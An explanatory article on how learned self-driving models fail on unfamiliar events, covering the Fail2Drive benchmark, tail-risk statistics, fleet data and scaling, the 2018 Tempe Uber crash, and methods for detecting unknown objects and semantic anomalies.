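In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the model. CARLA arranges the parked cars in a recognisable pattern for this event, and PlanT 2.0 slowed down before the car had moved. The simulator times the car's exit by how fast the model approaches, so slowing down early delayed the exit. The model was then close to a car that should already have pulled out, a situation missing from its training data. Less than six metres from the car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. On its own, the early slowing might look like the kind of foresight that a rolling ball calls for.

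PlanT 2.0 also shows that causal confusion still affects how researchers build models. The model's input omits the car's current speed because including it made the driving worse overall. Without it, the model seemed to infer its speed from the speed limit, and it planned its braking for a pedestrian based on that estimate, even when the car was moving slowly.

A model can also use familiar places as shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues retrained the model without recordings from Town 13, the CARLA map that contains the official validation routes. Its score on those routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 out of 100. Removing Town 13 also cut the training data by almost 40% and left it less varied, which may explain part of the drop.

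Models trained on real streets also show signs of memorising places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained with and without drives from the test locations. At a wide junction in Boston without lane markings, two models trained with those drives followed the path the drives had taken, although nothing in the camera images marked it. When trained without them, the first model planned a right turn that left the road, while the second drifted left but still scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.90 before. In a tight hotel driveway in Las Vegas, the first model hit a parked car, and the second cut the curve without hitting anything. These two scenes do not show how often such failures happen, but they make it unlikely that models memorise places only in simulators.

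### Testing seven models on unfamiliar events

The PlanT 2.0 experiments mostly tested planned paths in edited scenes. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz then tested whole drives by seven learned models in *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark published in April 2026. It has 200 routes in Town 13, which average 219 metres and form 100 matched pairs. One route in each pair is ordinary CARLA driving. The other has the same road, traffic and destination, plus a change that the models have not met in training. The changes fall into 17 new classes of scenario, from animals crossing the road to parked cars at odd angles. The rules forbid training on any of these classes, although a model may have seen similar things in general collections of images and text.

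A drive succeeds if the car reaches the end in time without a collision or traffic violation. The researchers ran each model three times.

| Model | What it receives | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
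| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. The average success rate dropped from 63% to 48%, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the biggest fall even though it does not have to recognise anything in images, so errors in visual recognition cannot fully explain the falls. Orion had the smallest, but it also failed almost half of the ordinary routes, so its success rate had less room to fall.

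The results by category use the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues focus on the four models that drove reliably on ordinary routes, because percentage changes in very low scores mean little. UniAD, for instance, improved by 84% at steering round unfamiliar obstacles but still scored only 13 out of 100.

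| What the changed route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response rarely or never shown in training, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
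| Carrying on past something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

### Where the models failed

The most extreme scenario is a wall across the road. In four of the five versions, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it shows bricks. The right response is to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the wall. All four models scored about 100 points on the ordinary routes and zero in this scenario. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in it. A printed road might briefly fool a human driver too, so the other models' failures are more informative. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the wall as a flat surface whatever its picture shows. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, so the photograph cannot have misled it.

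When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. During training, the models had encountered only obstacles they could get past. In one drive, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

This failure probably depends on what is blocking the road. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested models on a road blocked by two parked cars, which left either no gap or one too narrow to count as passable. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11, while PlanT 2.0 stopped in only three and SimLingo hit the cars in all 12. So two of the models can stop for a closed road when the barrier is made of familiar cars. Those two still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left.

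Tests at construction sites confirmed what the edited inputs had suggested about PlanT 2.0. Its score dropped from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ had the opposite weakness, scoring 33 at ordinary construction sites and zero without the sign. SimLingo's score fell less, from 76 to 56. People would treat all of these sites as a closed part of the road.

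The researchers also put unfamiliar obstacles in the lane. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo each scored about 12 out of 100, and TransFuser++ scored 23. In one example, the lidar data clearly showed the obstacle, but TransFuser++ drew no box around it and drove into it, so a better sensor would not have helped. Many of the new objects came from the same library as CARLA's original ones, so unusual graphics are unlikely to explain the failures.

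In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car, which should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of the drives. In its written descriptions of the scene, it often said it was following a car or a cyclist when there was neither, so it had apparently learned to follow vehicles but not people.

SimLingo's written explanations have mixed effects in familiar scenarios too. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the model on Bench2Drive with and without the explanations. They improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

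### What carried over to unfamiliar events

The same benchmark also provides good evidence that models can learn more from imitation than a list of memorised objects. When the right response was to slow down or stop, the four strongest models lost only 7.2% on average. They often braked for animals, even though every pedestrian in their training data was a person. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, clearly visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes placed its pedestrian box around an animal's legs. A general concept of a living thing in the road would have covered pigs too, but the rule the models learned is still useful because it works for deer with no deer in the training data.

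Stickers and snow on stop signs made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, had stop violations in 33% of these scenarios, up from 6%, but mainly because it stopped too far before the line, which CARLA penalises, so this doesn't look like a failure to recognise the sign. A clearer shortcut appeared when another vehicle took the models' right of way. Only emergency vehicles had done this in training, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed more often when an ordinary car did it.

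The models also mostly ignored things that did not matter, such as crowds on the pavement or a picture of a child on an advertisement. The main exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved widely round a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone would normally be. The good scores in this category are less impressive than they look, because carrying on as normal is the right response in every scenario, so a model that detected nothing unusual would pass. The models also carried on as normal when they drove into walls.

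Further training on familiar scenarios can help with new ones. Zhong and colleagues applied their version of DAgger to SimLingo, using only CARLA's public training routes, and its success rate on the changed Fail2Drive routes rose from 55% to 66%. About a third of the drives still failed, but the improvement means that some of SimLingo's earlier failures with unfamiliar events were probably due to ordinary weaknesses in recovering from bad situations.

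### How far the results reach

Some pairs are matched more closely than others. Replacing a pedestrian with a zebra changes very little else, so a fall in the score is evidence of the effect of novelty. For the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane, the ordinary route is an empty stretch of road. Those comparisons mix novelty with difficulty, and part of the 53.6% fall would probably remain even if the models had trained on blocked roads. The results for single classes also depend on few drives, because the 100 changed routes are spread over 17 classes, or about six each.

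Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based driver on the same routes. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. This mainly shows that the routes can be completed. It doesn't show that hand-written rules are better than learning, because the researchers had extended the program specifically to handle the new scenarios, and it reads the true state of the simulator. Bulat and colleagues warn that such a program is unreliable even for testing whether a route can be completed. In one of their own scenarios, it drove into a vending machine on every run although there was enough room to pass. But this kind of error makes a solvable route look impossible, so it gives no reason to think that Fail2Drive was unfairly hard.

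CARLA's driving score can penalize a car for stopping correctly, because a car that stops does not complete its route. At the closed road, SimLingo pushed past the parked cars and averaged 52.2 points, while the rule-based driver stopped correctly and got 37.8. The problem matters less in Fail2Drive, where the blockage disappears after a minute and a car that waits can still finish. The success rate avoids the problem because any collision counts as a failure.

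All seven are research models, and Fail2Drive does not claim that their results carry over to real roads. The models learned to drive in CARLA, which has few objects and scripted events, by copying automated drivers that behave much the same way every time. Human drivers vary more, which may weaken some of the shortcuts, and companies with fleets on the road have far larger and more varied driving datasets. The Boston junction suggests that models still learn shortcuts from real recordings, but Fail2Drive cannot show how common these are in commercial robotaxis.

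It also has no scenario with a precursor like the ball. In the closest one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kind of object that never hid anyone in the training data, and the car can pass the test by braking once the pedestrian is visible.

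## How often new events occur and whether more data covers them

Companies with driverless fleets record far more driving than any research group, and they record more every day. Whether more data solves the problem of new events depends on how quickly fleets stop encountering unfamiliar ones and how much a model learns from the few examples they record of each.

### Estimating the chance of something new

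Suppose a fleet keeps a log of notable events, such as a mattress in the lane or a loose horse, and sorts them into kinds. Let N be the number of events in the log and n₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Then

P(the next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ n₁/N

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If we remove one event from the log at random, the chance that the rest of the log contains no other event of its kind is n₁/N, because this happens only when the removed event was the sole example of its kind. The chance that the next event on the road is of a kind missing from the full log is about the same.

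If a log of a million events contains 2,000 kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind is 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, a fleet that logs 10,000 notable events a day would encounter about 20 new kinds daily.

The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as the logged ones, so it is too low for a fleet about to enter its first snowy city. It also depends on how engineers define a kind of event. If they group mattresses, sofas and ladders as "large debris", many of the kinds seen only once disappear from the count, although a model may still treat a ladder differently from a mattress. The log also omits events that neither the car nor a person noticed.

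### The shape of the tail

How quickly new kinds of event become rarer as data grows depends on how the probabilities fall from common kinds to rare ones. Suppose the k-th most common kind has probability c/k², where c is about 0.61 so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a log of N events, that kind should appear about N·c/k² times, which is less than once when k exceeds √(cN), or about 780 for a million events. Most kinds beyond that point are still missing from the log, and together they have a probability of about √(c/N), or 0.08%. Increasing the log a hundredfold, to a hundred million events, raises the cutoff to about 7,800 and reduces the unseen share tenfold, to 0.008%.

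Other tails give very different returns:

| Probability of the k-th commonest kind | Unseen share falls in proportion to | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves from each kind to the next | 1/N | 10 times as much |
| Proportional to 1/k³ | 1/N^(2/3) | 32 times |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 1/N^(1/2) | 100 times |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.5 | 1/N^(1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.2 | 1/N^(1/6) | 1,000,000 times |

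A company can work out which row applies to it by calculating n₁/N after ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million events. Under the 1/k² law, this ratio should drop by a factor of about 3.2 at each step.

A growing fleet can encounter more new events per day even as the share of events that are new falls. If a company has four times as many cars and four times as much data as before, the chance that any one event is new halves under the 1/k² law. But the cars encounter four times as many events a day, so the number of new ones doubles.

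The engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving has a heavy tail, meaning that the combined risk from its many rare events is too large to ignore. Koopman compares training data to a million lottery tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the tickets would almost certainly not include it, and anyone who studied only those tickets would miss the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile.

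A group of 100 hazards that each occur once in a million miles would produce one event every 10,000 miles on average, and so would a group of 100,000 hazards that each occur once in a billion miles. After 100 million miles, a fleet would have met each of the 100 hazards about a hundred times, and its engineers could fix the system's response to all of them. It would have met fewer than a tenth of the 100,000, so even if every fix worked, more than 90% of the risk from that group would remain.

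Many of Koopman's examples are new arrangements of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should make a normal stop. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any reasonable dataset includes. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

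Koopman says that the number of such cases is, for practical purposes, infinite. An infinite number of cases doesn't by itself make the problem hopeless, since the 1/k² tail also has infinitely many kinds of event and the unseen share still shrinks steadily as data grows. The remaining risk depends on how fast that share shrinks and how dangerous the unseen events are. Koopman accepts this and asks whether companies can catch enough cases for people to tolerate the risk that remains. Koopman expects that to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all, but gives no measurement of the tail to support this.

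### How many miles without a death are enough

A company can also count failures without listing kinds of events. If the chance of a failure in each mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This equals 5% when rn = 3.0. After n miles without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

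Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the exact version of this formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it was no worse. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. The study also worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to support stronger claims, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

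| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it really is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

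Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has driven distances of this size while carrying passengers. It had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reported 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

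Waymo has driven far enough to support every claim in the table about injuries and crashes, if its safety record is good enough. For deaths, it has reached only the smallest mileage in the table, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million miles. Reaching the 11 billion miles needed for the strongest claim would take another 53 years at the pace of spring 2026, or just under six if its yearly mileage kept doubling.

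The formula also assumes that the cars and the roads stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the earlier miles. Human crash rates also vary widely with the kind of driving, so a company can pick a flattering comparison. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who considers the RAND conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. If Waymo updated its software weekly and only miles on the current version counted, it would never have more than about 3.9 million. That rule is too strict, because an update presumably leaves most of the driving unchanged, but nobody knows exactly how much the old miles should count.

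The rule of three also applies to a single kind of event. If Waymo's cars have never met some hazard in 271.3 million miles, it could still occur as often as once in 90 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they could meet the hazard about 33,000 times a year.

### Why a model learns little from rare events

Even when the training data includes a rare event, it may barely affect the model. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), and their 2022 preprint gives the mathematics.

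For each clip in a training batch, the computer calculates the gradient, the direction to change the network's weights to improve the result on that clip. It then averages the gradients and changes the weights slightly in the average direction. If one clip in a million shows a near miss and each batch has 500 clips, only about one batch in 2,000 contains a near miss, and the computer averages that clip's gradient with those of 499 ordinary clips.

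Let ρ be the share of safety-critical clips. Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the gradient for safety. One averages over all clips, and the other counts the ordinary clips as zero. If the ordinary clips' gradients cancel out on average, both methods give the right answer in the long run, but the first is much noisier:

variance(all clips) ≥ variance(critical clips only)/ρ

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, the variance is at least a million times greater. More data reduces the noise, but a company would need about a million times as many clips to regain the same precision.

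The factor of a million also depends on gradients typically being as large for ordinary clips as for critical ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is plausible early in training, when the weights are still mostly random. Later, the model fits ordinary clips well and their gradients shrink, while clips it gets badly wrong still produce large gradients. The idea that ordinary clips contribute nothing to safety is also too strict. Models in the Fail2Drive tests often braked for deer after training only on human pedestrians, so they must have learned something useful about a rare event from common ones.

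Liu and Feng's most direct remedy is to train only on the critical clips. Choosing them is difficult because the set must include near misses as well as crashes, but leave out the uneventful seconds before a crash. They also warn that training on too many emergencies can make a system overestimate how often other people do dangerous things and therefore drive too cautiously. Developers can also create extra examples of rare events in a simulator.

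### How driving models improve with data

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its developers add data, parameters or computing power. In the largest published study for driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of every road user's movements, then predicts what eight road users, which can include Waymo's own car, will do over the next 11 seconds.

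The prediction error L fell with the amount of computing C according to

L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. To make the best use of ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues then had the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures also fell along a similar curve as computing power increased. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish that driving performance follows a power law.

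The floor on prediction error may exist because people are partly unpredictable, however much data a model has. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the sparse description of each scene. That description covers road users, lanes and traffic lights, so a mattress could affect the prediction only if the perception software had listed it as a road user.

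The study doesn't report whether predictions of rare events improved as fast as predictions of common ones. Most of its data is dull driving such as going straight, and the overall error would look almost the same if the rarest 0.03% of clips had not improved at all. The simulator runs are somewhat better evidence because the researchers picked scenarios for variety and interest, but the study reports only one total for them. The results do show that progress can be uneven, since predictions of the Waymo car's own path improved faster than predictions of other vehicles.

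Other studies suggest that the choice of data matters a great deal. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zheng and others that used 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 types of scenario. Performance followed a power law there too, and it improved greatly when the share of long-tail scenarios was raised. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. This suggests that performance on rare events lags when data are collected at random, although it is not a direct comparison of how fast performance improves on rare and common events.

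*DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports a slightly different pattern from a study by Naumann and others, in which scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. Under a logarithmic pattern, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Under a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same percentage, not counting any error that more data can't remove. In both cases, each further improvement of the same size takes more data than the last.

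In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing training data. They divide a dataset into domains, fit a scaling law to each, and repeatedly add clips from whichever domain they predict will raise the driving score most. Their method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data. This result shows that much of a large dataset can add little to performance, but the method can only choose among clips already recorded.

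Clips of rare driving events are scarce. *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's public collection of long-tail driving, has 4,021 clips, about 12 hours in total, of situations with a frequency below 0.03% in daily driving. If that is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of them at random would take at least 40,000 hours on the road. Driving in these situations is also hard to score. A car may have good reason to partly leave the road to avoid an emergency, but a test can mark this as an error if it compares the car's path with one recorded path or penalises any departure from the road.

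### The dispute over fleet data

A large fleet can record rare events because it drives so many miles. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras that can send clips back to the company. A million cars driving 30 miles a day each would meet a once-in-a-billion-miles event about every 33 days. They would also record how a human driver handled it, which imitation learning needs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's cars handle "one in a million events" every week. Waymo also argues that a few large models trained on vast datasets benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, and that models should learn what is relevant in a scene from data instead of relying on engineers' assumptions.

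Even a large fleet may collect rare events too slowly. If a model needs a hundred examples of an event that happens once in a billion miles, a fleet of a million cars would take nine years to collect them. The cars also have to recognise which clips are worth sending. A hard swerve is easy to detect automatically, but a driver who eases off the accelerator for a ball in the road produces only a small dip in speed.

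Waymo, the developer with the most driverless miles, considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road. In addition to collecting fleet data, it uses simulation to test some of the rarest cases before its cars encounter them. It also runs a separate onboard system that checks every path the main models propose.

Koopman even disputes that a company can fix each problem once it has the data. One school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but the attempt failed. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior hard to remove because engineers cannot easily tell which data would change it, but calls this speculation. Koopman also points out that the world keeps changing, so some of what a fleet has learned goes out of date.

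The two sides disagree partly about what counts as covered. A model doesn't need a recording of every animal if it brakes for anything with legs, so the Good-Turing estimate can overstate the danger. The estimate can also understate the danger, as construction zones show. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in. Construction zones are common, and the recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used included them, so they would have counted as seen long ago in a log of kinds of event. But their layout differs from one site to the next, just as the rings that beat KataGo differed from one another.

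## Detecting objects and scenes that fit no known category

Even a very large fleet will keep encountering objects that are missing from its training data. A car could still respond sensibly if its software detected that an object was unfamiliar. A standard classifier cannot do this, because it assigns every object to one of its existing categories.

### Why a classifier must pick a known label

A classifier computes a raw score z for each of its K categories. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

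p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier has to share out all of its confidence among the categories it knows. Suppose a model knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and its camera shows a mattress standing on end in the road. Its scores might look like this:

| Object | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Softmax result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
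| Person walking | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 11% car, 7% cyclist, 82% pedestrian |
| Mattress on end | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 11% car, 7% cyclist, 82% pedestrian |

The mattress scores much lower than the person in every category, but softmax gives both the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between an object's scores.

Besides its known categories, an object detector usually has a "background" option, which means that it draws no box. It may therefore give an unfamiliar object the wrong label or miss it. Engineers can add an "other" category, but they have to train the detector on examples of it, and the next strange object may resemble none of them. They also have to decide how the car should treat objects with that label.

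### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and predicted too late that she would cross the car's lane.

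The software forecast each object's path from its category, the usual goal of things in that category, and its earlier positions. Three design choices made this unreliable:

- When an object's category changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.
- Objects in the category "other" had no goal. The software assumed that they would stay still, and it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
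- Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either. The software could still work out from their movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The labels kept changing as the woman walked towards the car's lane:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
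| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do because it was worried about false alarms. The human operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer too late. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

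A correct forecast could have prevented the crash even as late as when the label first changed to "bicycle". The car was then about 48 metres away, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres and braked in time. This was a fairly easy test, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong. Keeping the earlier positions is the more general of the two forecasting changes, because it helps with any object whose label is unstable. The new goal helps only with pedestrians that the software recognises as pedestrians.

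### Scoring how unfamiliar something is

Open-set recognition lets a classifier reject inputs that fit none of its known categories. In open-world object detection, the detector also draws boxes around unknown objects. People later name the examples it has collected, and the model learns the new categories without forgetting the old ones. To train a detector to find unknown objects, researchers can mark regions of the training images that look like objects but have no human label.

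Many of these methods compute a novelty score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. In the example above it is 0.18 for both the mattress and the person, so no threshold can separate them. The highest raw score works better there, because it is 3.0 for the mattress and 8.0 for the person. But a network can give a high raw score to something it has never seen, such as a statue that looks enough like a person.

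Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers x that its inner layers compute from a picture. One of them is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the features in familiar pictures, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If there is only one feature and it typically varies by 2 around its average, a picture whose feature value is 6 away from the average has a distance of 3.

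Engineers often set the threshold using pictures from ordinary driving, for instance so that only 5% of familiar pictures exceed it. If the software checks two pictures a second, it will then raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more unfamiliar objects.

### Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel in an image a novelty score, so it can show where an unknown object is. Networks trained on a fixed set of classes are "ill-equipped to handle previously-unseen objects", according to the benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Its Anomaly track covers objects of any unfamiliar category anywhere in the image, and its Obstacle track covers anything lying on the road, familiar or not.

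Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, has a Static part with objects pasted into street scenes and a Lost and Found part with photographs of real, often very small obstacles. The strange objects in the Anomaly track were in the original photographs, unlike those in Static. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), they fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street scenes.

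Researchers usually report average precision and the false-positive rate. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to anomalies, and a perfect score is 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. For each benchmark, the table lists the method with the highest average precision in a comparison from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), which also introduces a new method of that name.

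| Benchmark | Best method | Average precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Anomaly | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Obstacle | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| RoadAnomaly | PixOOD | 96.4% | 4.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |

On Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.06%. Progress has been fast. The 2022 method PEBAL had an average precision of 49.1% on the Anomaly track and 5.0% on the Obstacle track.

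These percentages make the methods look closer to practical use than they are. In a picture of two million pixels, a false-positive rate of 2.5% can mean up to 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels, enough to fill a square more than 220 pixels wide. A planner also needs detections of whole objects, which benchmarks measure with an F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of objects missed. The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scored 48.7% on the Anomaly track and 70.1% on the Obstacle track. If a method has as many false alarms as missed objects, a score of 48.7% means it finds about half of the objects and about half of its alarms are false.

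Many anomaly detectors also learn a shortcut. Researchers often train them on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs, and a network can find these objects by their unusual texture alone. Mu and colleagues therefore moved objects that belong in the street scenes, such as those from the roadside, onto the road. People removed the pictures that looked physically impossible, which left about 6,000. Adding these to the training data raised LARAD's average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. Some of this modest gain may come from having more training pictures.

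LARAD still raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains because nothing like them had appeared in its training scenes. It was also weak on small obstacles. Its average precision on Lost and Found was 77.8%, which Mu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the layout of the surroundings. But it is fast enough to be useful. It processes a picture in 0.07 seconds on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 30 mph travels about a metre.

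A car can ignore many false alarms if it can locate the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines an outline of the road with a check by CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. The method needs no extra training and reached 92.8% on the Anomaly track, not far behind the best trained methods. Such a system would ignore mountains, but it would need an exception for anything about to enter the road.

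### Familiar things in the wrong context

A scene can be confusing even when every object in it is familiar. When one Tesla drove behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, its display showed a stream of traffic lights flying through the car. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies. The perception software has arguably identified the traffic lights and stop signs correctly, so its measured uncertainty may stay low.

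Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that uses a language model to look for these combinations:

1. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts categories written in ordinary words lists what it finds, with phrases such as "near the road" or "on a billboard".
2. A program inserts the list into a prompt that contains worked examples.
3. The language model reasons step by step about whether anything in the scene could confuse the car.

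The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on 50 anomalies, including stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and unusual objects such as an elephant in the next lane. It was compared with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the object detector is. The false alarm rate is the share of checks that raised an alarm when no anomaly was in view.

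| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring was lenient, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. The same rule applied to the Mahalanobis distance, which raised about as many false alarms but caught only half as many anomalies. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the language model contributed something the older methods lacked.

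At two checks a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, which would make the car undrivable if it slowed down each time. Most of the errors came from the scene descriptions. In one case, the object detector described a real stop sign as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and the language model could not check this.

The older methods remain useful for catching the object detector's own mistakes. In another test by Elhafsi and colleagues, SCOD flagged 80% of these mistakes and the language model only 9%, with similar false alarm rates of over 40%. A language model that receives only a list of objects usually fails to flag a wrong list if it is plausible.

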